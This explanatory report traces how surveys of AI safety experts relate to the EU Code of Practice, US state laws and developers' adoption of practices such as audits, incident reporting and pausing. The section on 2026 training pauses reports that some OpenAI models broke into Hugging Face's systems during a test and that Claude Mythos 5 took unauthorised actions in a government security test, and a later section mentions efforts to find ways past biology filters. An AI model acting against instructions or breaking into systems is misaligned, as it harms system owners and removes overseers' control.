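1. Companies experiment with different practices.
2. Best practices emerge.
3. Standards bodies draw on the best practices.
4. Legislators write the standards into law.

Dangerous capability evaluations show how a survey could help turn one company's practice into law. OpenAI experimented with the practice by commissioning an outside group to test GPT-4. In the survey, nearly every specialist agreed that developers should run such tests, which suggests an emerging best practice. A standards body could then specify the tests, and a legislature could require developers to follow the standard.

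The team acknowledged that the steps often overlap and listed places where the findings might help with standards and laws. In May 2023 the EU AI Act was still a proposal, and its treatment of general-purpose models was in dispute. The UK had just published a white paper on AI regulation, and the White House had invited the heads of several developers to discuss risks. Researchers were also adapting the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, to general-purpose models.

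The EU adopted a legal duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" before it specified how to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said it was unclear what the duty meant in practice. The Code of Practice supplied the detail in July 2025. A survey can still help drafters choose specific measures at that stage, but legislators have already decided to regulate.

Drafters at that stage can also look at what companies already do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with leading companies' existing practices and commitments. If a company says a measure is unworkable, drafters can reply more convincingly by pointing to a competitor that already does it than by citing the agreement of 51 specialists.

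### What would count as influence

Drafters may cite a survey to defend a provision they had already decided on, so a citation shows that they knew of the survey but not that it influenced the provision.

To show that a survey changed a legal text, we would need an earlier version without the relevant provision, a later version with it, and some reason to attribute the change to the survey, such as a drafter's explanation. Resemblance between a survey and a law is weak evidence because the survey teams took their lists from companies' practices and research papers, and lawmakers read many of the same things.

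### The UK paper of October 2023

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) appeared five months after the survey of 50 practices. It describes nine groups of practices for frontier developers. Many of these practices match those in the survey, including risk assessment before training and before release, outside testing, bug bounties, identity checks on customers and preparations to pause development.

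None of the paper's seven footnotes cites the survey, though one cites a different paper led by Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the survey, in a passage on training data that could make a model more dangerous. The government thanked the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which ran the survey, among the organisations that had commented on drafts, discussed research questions or suggested practices. GovAI's staff could have passed on the survey's results then. But six of the nine groups come from commitments that leading companies made in July 2023, which are a more obvious source for much of the list.

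The government's suggestions also differ from the survey's ratings. It suggested that developers tell the authorities before deploying a model that has reached a risk threshold, and share details of their risk assessments with other AI companies. Two similar practices, notifying a government body and notifying other developers before deployment, were among the five lowest-rated in the survey. Two of the nine groups, on labelling AI-generated material and auditing training data, had no counterpart among the 50 statements.

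The government called the paper a "potential menu" for a few companies and told readers not to treat it as policy that must be enacted.

The UK paper also influenced the 2024 survey, because Uuk and colleagues took many of their 27 measures from it. A lawmaker who cites the survey in favour of one of those measures is citing experts' reactions to a list that a government had already published. The ratings still add information, since respondents could reject a measure and sometimes did, but they don't show that the experts would have proposed the measure themselves.

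### The EU Code of Practice

The 2024 survey's best chance to influence lawmaking was the EU Code. Uuk and colleagues built the survey around the AI Act's systemic risks and wrote that codes of practice should draw on such research. Their paper is dated 14 November 2024, two weeks before the deadline for comments on the first draft of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Participants who had the paper could have submitted it as feedback. Two more drafts followed, and according to the feedback form, the final Code should reflect participants' submissions "as far as possible".

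The introductions to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) both attribute changes to a thorough review of stakeholders' feedback, but this general credit doesn't show which submission led to which change. The "EU survey" mentioned in both introductions was the online form for comments, not a poll of experts.

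Incident reporting received the highest ratings in the 2024 survey, with 91% agreement, and the final Code covers the reporting of serious incidents, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. This overlap is weak evidence that the survey influenced the Code, because legislators had already required such reporting in the AI Act from developers whose models pose systemic risk. The Act entered into force in August 2024, the month in which the experts answered.

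Outside testing would be a better place to look for the survey's influence, because the Act allowed developers to do the testing themselves. If a later draft of the Code had required more outside testing, and a drafter had attributed the change to the experts' ratings, that would be good evidence that the survey influenced the Code.

Rishi Bommasani, the 2024 paper's last-named author, was a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency and copyright. A note on the paper's first page discloses his connection with the Code. The European Commission announced the chairs and vice-chairs at the end of September 2024, after the experts had answered, so the appointment can't have shaped the questions. It could have affected how the team presented the results, and readers need the disclosure to judge that.

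Anderljung was a vice-chair of the working group on developers' internal risk management and governance. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Anderljung was one of six vice-chairs who drafted the safety and security chapter with three chairs.

The Code and the 2023 paper match most closely in this area. The final Code mentions a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team, all of which Schuett and colleagues had recommended, as examples of who could hold particular responsibilities for systemic risk. However, survey respondents gave these three unremarkable ratings, so drafters had no reason from the survey to choose them over other practices. Banks have also organised risk management this way for years. If the 2023 team had any influence on this part of the Code, it more likely came from Anderljung's knowledge of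 the subject than from the survey's results.

### California and other US states

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and asked three experts to lead a report on frontier AI. Bommasani was one of the two lead writers of the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which informed SB 53, a law California passed in 2025.

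The report covers third-party assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, the three measures that respondents to the 2024 survey most often put in their top ten. But its 145 references include neither that survey nor the 2023 one. They do include seven works with Bommasani as first or sole author, so reluctance to cite one's own work can't explain the omission.

The writers relied mainly on historical cases. They argued for transparency by citing tobacco companies, which hid their own research on the harms of smoking, and for outside assessment by citing oil companies, whose internal climate forecasts contradicted their public statements. Unlike agreement ratings, these cases show what can happen when an industry controls the evidence about its own products. The weakness of the comparison is that AI developers may not behave like tobacco companies.

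On thresholds, the report concluded that training compute might work best as an "initial filter" for finding companies that deserve more scrutiny. Respondents to the thresholds survey took a similar view, but that survey came out in August 2025, two months after the report. The report instead cited four other works, including a paper by Leonie Koessler and Lennart Heim; Heim also co-authored the 2023 survey. In this case, research reached policymakers as an argument about how to use compute thresholds rather than as survey results.

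The report's references don't establish how legislatures used these surveys. Witnesses and lobbyists could have cited one in a letter or at a hearing on SB 1047, SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. A citation would show that an advocate found the survey useful, but it wouldn't alone show that the survey changed a vote or a clause.

### Survey authors as advisers

Several survey authors have also advised policymakers or proposed rules in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises research for policymakers, cites two of Jonas Schuett's other papers, one on dividing responsibility for risk within a company and one on AI ethics boards. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) thanks Anderljung for comments. Noemi Dreksler, who worked on the 2023 and 2024 surveys, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes outside audits of frontier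 developers.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* describes the organisation's work as "directly informing policymaking processes" in the UK, Europe and the United States. This is plausible because many GovAI researchers appear in these documents. But the claim covers all of GovAI's work, not just its surveys, and research organisations have an interest in showing funders that governments listen to them.

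This overlap can lead to double counting. A policymaker who finds support for audits in a survey, a detailed proposal and an adviser's comments may think three independent sources agree, even though the same few people contributed to all three.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, had a more direct role because its AI unit helped run the thresholds survey to inform the OECD's own work on AI policy. It can't impose thresholds on companies, so its member governments would still have to act on the results.

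### How opponents have replied

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected to settling for a solution without an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Surveys of specialists can't provide that analysis, because they record what people believe about AI systems and don't measure the systems. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill, then became one of the three leaders of the California report.

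The working group received over 60 submissions on the report's March 2025 draft, with academia, business and civil society each supplying at least a quarter. Some commenters rejected the comparison with tobacco and oil companies, arguing that AI developers are more cooperative because they publish safety reports and organise red teaming. Others wrote that third-party evaluation was immature and lacked standards, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. Commenters also complained about the cost of incident reporting, doubted the state's technical expertise and warned against overregulation.

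Not everyone who raised these points opposed regulation. Respondents to the 2024 survey also complained that auditors had no standard methods, but most still expected audits to reduce risk.

Most of these objections are compatible with expert agreement. Someone can accept that 98% of the specialists surveyed in 2023 favoured third-party audits and still think it too early to require them by law, because there are too few competent auditors. A survey asking auditors how many models they could examine each year might answer that objection, which a larger survey with the same questions would not.

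The working group's summary of the comments mentions no rival survey of experts, though opponents could have cited one. In the University College London survey, most AI researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks. Since August 2025, opponents could also have cited the thresholds survey, in which private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute thresholds to select systems for scrutiny. The second result is more relevant to a law because it concerns a specific rule.

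The influence of the comments is better documented than that of any survey. After the consultation, the working group published a list of its main changes and attributed them to further review, the feedback and the pace of AI progress. For example, it strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on training compute and clarified that the legal protections it discussed were for outside researchers, not AI companies.

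### A strong use and a weak one

Schuett and colleagues proposed both a strong and a weak use of their survey in one passage of their 2023 paper. They were addressing CEN-CENELEC, a partnership of two European standards organisations that was writing risk management standards for the AI Act.

The recommendation to include dangerous capability evaluations in risk assessment is a strong use of the survey. No respondent disagreed that developers should conduct them. To support the recommendation, the survey only needs to show whether informed people think these evaluations belong in a standard, and its respondents included many of the field's leading specialists. A standards body would still have to decide which tests to require, how often developers should run them and what should happen after a bad result.

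The recommendation that developers pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities has somewhat weaker support, because a standard has to define "sufficiently dangerous" and the survey did not define the term.

It is a weak use of the survey to claim that its findings "stress the importance" of several risk governance practices, including a customised framework for enterprise risk management. That framework scored well below the survey's average, and a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" when asked about it. There may be good reasons to require one, but they would have to come from experience in industries like banking and insurance, which already use such frameworks.

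## How many of the practices endorsed in 2023 have developers adopted?

Of 16 practices chosen from across the range of scores in the 2023 survey, nine are now an established part of at least one leading developer's work or a legal requirement in at least one jurisdiction. Developers follow another six only partly or occasionally. No developer claims to have the last one, security strong enough to keep out intelligence agencies. The practices with the highest scores are the most widely adopted, but developers had already started or announced most of them before the survey. Among the practices that no developer was known to follow in 2023, developers were no more likely to adopt those with higher scores.

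### Doing, promising and being bound

A developer can follow a practice once, promise to follow it in future, or be legally required to follow it. A company that pauses training after an accident may not pause the next time. If it writes the pause into a policy, outsiders know what to expect, but the company can rewrite the policy. Anthropic issued five versions of its own policy between February and July 2026. A legal duty still applies if the company changes its mind, though it depends on a regulator that can detect violations.

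The table compares developers' practices in late 2026 with what Schuett and colleagues found in public information in May 2023. "None reported" means they described no developer as following the practice, though some may have done so privately. Their review covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Meta or xAI, which launched two months after the survey. Where the table names one company, others may also follow the practice.

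| Practice | 2023 score | May 2023 | Late 2026 | Voluntary or required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.90 | Already common | Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months | Required in the EU and California |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.88 | Three developers were working on them | Part of developers' safety frameworks | Required in the EU |
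| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | OpenAI planned them | Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic | Voluntary in the US; in the EU Code, with exceptions |
| Red teaming by outsiders | 1.76 | Common at three developers | Continues, alongside automated attacks | EU requires such testing, but staff may do it |
| Reporting safety incidents | 1.72 | None reported | OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious incidents in July | Required in the EU and California; New York from 2027 |
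| Pausing training of dangerous models | 1.61 | None reported | OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training | Voluntary in the US; conditional in the EU Code |
| Bug bounties | 1.50 | OpenAI had one | Anthropic ran several in 2026 | Voluntary |
| Military-grade security | 1.40 | None reported | Research projects and partial measures | Lower standard required in the EU |
| Board risk committee | 1.39 | None reported | OpenAI has a board safety committee | Voluntary |
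| Chief risk officer | 1.38 | None reported | An Anthropic officer has part of the role | Voluntary |
| Identity checks on customers | 1.35 | OpenAI recommended them | Anthropic limits some access to trusted users | Voluntary |
| Third-party governance audits | 1.34 | None reported | Anthropic promises a yearly review of procedures | Illinois requires audits from 2028 |
| Internal audit team | 1.29 | None reported | Anthropic promises internal reviews | Voluntary |
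| Checks before internal use | 0.97 | None reported | Anthropic has a review process | California requires reports on internal risks |
| Notifying a government before deployment | 0.90 | None reported | US agencies can get early access | Voluntary in the US; required in the EU |
| Avoiding capability jumps | 0.64 | None reported | Anthropic kept one model from the public | Voluntary |

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

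Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, four months after the survey. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy set out capability levels and the safety measures each would need. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the measures in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

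Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, when it announced a rewritten policy (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reported that an executive argued unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do leading safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

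Participants in the 2023 workshop had raised much the same problem as an obstacle to best practices. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a single company, but every competitor can make it too, and if they all do, nobody pauses. A pledge that applies only when competitors are also careful does little to restrain a company in a race, when pausing would set it back the most.

The current policy has three commitments that depend on competitors:

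- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it loses its lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until it matches or exceeds their protection.
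- If a competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but does not promise a delay.

None of these includes a promise to delay in a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

The first two commitments also depend on when Anthropic decides that a model is highly capable, which it does using a threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to reach twice its previous rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one year would then be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

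Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026. Under the July version, AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes don't count, even if progress would have been far slower without them.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a November filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a safety document concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The two statements are consistent because the filing concerns the company's research as a whole and the safety document concerns one model. But they leave it unclear whether the commitments on highly capable models already apply.

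### Pauses without a pledge

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in the summer of 2026, after Anthropic had dropped its pledge. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks because several of its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a government security test, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

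These companies did pause, but only after their models had acted against instructions. The specialists had endorsed pausing when a developer *detects* dangerous capabilities, which could be before any harm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

Anthropic later delayed training more deliberately, postponing pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls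 for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei had recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models come after AI starts rapidly improving itself, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the waiting periods would total 84 days. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each period.

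However, Anthropic announced the waiting period in advance, and it applies even when nobody has found a problem. This partly meets Adler's demand for predictability, although the waiting period is still an experiment that the company can end.

OpenAI has argued against leaving such decisions to companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI said democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and no single lab should decide the pace of innovation. Amodei also wants legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes measures that include speed limits on AI that improves itself, but it describes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. If a law bound every developer, none would lose ground to a less careful competitor by obeying it.

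### What a company's framework guarantees

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for severe risks and decides whether to release a model. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examines what the framework demands, requests, encourages or allows. It finds that the framework requests evaluations for a small minority of AI risks but does not demand any, and that it does not guarantee the money, time or independence that evaluators would need.

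The study also concludes that the framework encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm and allows the chief executive alone to deploy more dangerous ones, especially if competitors have done so. A board committee is supposed to hold the chief executive to account, but the study finds that the framework does not require it to.

The study analyzes a text, and companies can behave better than their texts require. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of its Astra model in 2026 because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. Still, the study is a reason not to treat a published framework as proof that a company has adopted the practices in it. The scorecard of 12 companies' frameworks from 2025, which had a median score of 16% for identifying risks, supports the same caution.

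Anthropic's policy also gives the final decision to its own leaders. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, must also approve it.

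In return for this flexibility, Anthropic promises to publish more of its reasoning. In each risk report, it must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk, how its practices have changed, and which safety goals it missed. It must also admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models pose the same risk. Outsiders can use these reports to criticise the company's decisions but can't reverse them.

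### The White House accord

In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that the White House was considering making the terms binding. Anthropic also attended the meeting.

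The accord matters most for Meta and xAI, which were not part of the 2023 baseline. It commits them in principle to outside audits and board oversight, both of which survey respondents wanted. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". A signature therefore shows that a company has promised outside audits, but we would need to see the audits to know whether it has adopted them.

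### Outside audits

Outside audits have advanced further than most practices that were only plans in 2023. That year, Schuett and colleagues found no statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic about commissioning such audits. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, independently assess its models and safety practices. A month later, METR reported that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

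Anthropic's written policy commits the company to less than this. It requires an outside review only when a risk report both covers highly capable models and leaves out so much from its public version that readers can't judge the conclusions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Reviewers assess the report's evidence and reasoning and have 30 days to comment. Because Anthropic doesn't publish a risk report with every new model, a model can be on sale before anyone outside has reviewed its report, whereas the 2023 statement called for audits before deployment.

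The policy is stricter about who may review. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. The policy also excludes teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with companies like Anthropic. These rules partly address the concern that auditors and developers belong to the same small community. Reviewers may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

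### Officers, committees and internal audits

OpenAI's board now has a Safety and Security Committee, which is the clearest example of a developer filling one of the gaps in risk governance that Schuett and colleagues pointed out.

Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, and handles reports that someone has broken the policy. The officer is a "designated member of staff" responsible for one policy on catastrophic risks, while a chief risk officer would be a senior executive in charge of all risk management.

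Respondents endorsed an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews but doesn't specify who carries them out. About once a year, it will also hire an outside party to check whether it followed its main procedures. That reviewer could check, for example, whether Anthropic published every report on time, but would not judge whether the reports' conclusions were right.

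### Bounties and customer checks

Bug bounties have spread without any legal requirement. OpenAI had a programme by May 2023, and Anthropic ran bounties from April to September 2026 on the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic compared the results with those of an automated attack system it had built, which it wanted to find at least as many ways past the filters as all the bounty participants combined. Anthropic declared this goal met in October.

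This improves testing, but automated attacks run by a company's own staff don't replace outside red teaming. Outsiders can look for problems the company didn't think of and have less reason to keep quiet about them.

Developers have adopted identity checks less evenly. The 2023 statement was that developers should screen customers before giving them any access to powerful models. Anthropic's policy provides for access controls on trusted users whom it exempts from certain filters, such as those on biology. These controls cover the riskiest access but leave most customers unscreened.

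### Security against governments

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its main security standard so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders or by insiders working for a government. It argued that the models of the time did not justify protection against either group.

The 2026 policy recommends that the whole industry reach roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND once AI can automate research. Level four is meant to stop most ordinary operations by the most capable cyber powers, but not their top-priority ones. Anthropic does not promise to reach this level by itself. Its own plan includes comprehensive logging of its AI development and "moonshot" research projects on security. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April 2026, and cut most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters.

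### Low-rated practices that advanced

Checking models before internal use scored poorly in 2023, perhaps because the statement's example of such use, writing code, seemed harmless. Internal models now do a growing share of AI research and have access to sensitive systems, so a misaligned model could do serious damage before any customer uses it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how the company reviews models before deploying them internally. The company's scaling policy also requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. Anthropic has since delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. The company can still publish the analysis after staff have started using a model, so outsiders may learn of a problem late.

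Notifying governments was also near the bottom of the list. Under a June 2026 US executive order, agencies must develop a classified test for identifying the most capable models. Developers can then give the government confidential access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners (Internet Governance Project, 2026). Sharing a model this way is voluntary, but it goes beyond the notice that respondents rated, because officials can examine the model.

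There is much less evidence that developers avoid capability jumps. Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public in spring 2026 because the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. That decision responded to a particular danger, whereas under the 2023 statement a developer would hold back any model far more capable than existing ones, even if tests found nothing wrong.

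### What the laws now require

| Law | Dates | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models from attackers |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
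| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit |

The EU imposes the broadest duties. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's compute threshold. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice agree to use independent outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They also agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Of these rules, this commitment is the closest to the 2023 statement on pausing, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

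Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

California's SB 53 makes some promises legally binding, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate document from its scaling policy, so breaking a promise in the scaling policy is not automatically illegal. The law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

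New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is little for such companies, so publicity may deter them more than the fine. Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

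None of the three state laws requires a chief risk officer, a bug bounty or protection against intelligence agencies. Lawmakers have mostly required developers to assess risks, disclose information and accept outside checks, but let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Did higher scores lead to adoption?

In May 2023 developers were doing, planning or recommending six of the 16 practices: risk assessment, capability evaluations, model audits, red teaming, bug bounties and identity checks. Respondents gave these six an average score of 1.70, compared with 1.26 for the other ten. The higher average is to be expected, since Schuett and colleagues took many of their statements from companies' practices and plans.

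The other ten are a better test of influence. Four of them are now established: incident reporting, a board risk committee, checks before internal use, and notifying governments. Their average score in 2023 was about 1.25, compared with 1.28 for the six that developers follow only partly, occasionally or not at all. Reclassifying one practice could reverse this small difference, and some of the classifications are debatable. The board risk committee, for example, counts as established although only OpenAI is known to have one. But there is no sign that a high score helped a new practice to spread.

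The burden on developers is a more plausible explanation. Incident reports and notices to governments take some staff time but don't stop a company from selling its model. Pausing and military-grade security scored higher than a board committee or internal checks, but a developer that adopts them can lose its lead.

Other events also explain the changes better than the survey does. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after their models attacked real systems. By then, more than 1,100 employees of leading developers had signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development, and some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. Amodei also says that other companies become more interested in a responsible practice when recruits turn them down and tell them they chose Anthropic because of it.

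Company policies have also shaped the law. GovAI describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. In those cases legislators took up a practice that companies had already adopted, much as the 2023 team had predicted, but this could have happened without the survey.

The survey may still have had some effect. At least one Anthropic employee responded to it, and the company announced its Responsible Scaling Officer and its pledge to pause four months later. The timing fits, but companies had other reasons to adopt both ideas, and there is no public account of the survey changing a decision. Internal records could settle the question if they showed that a developer used the list to look for gaps, as Schuett and colleagues suggested, and then adopted a practice it hadn't already planned.
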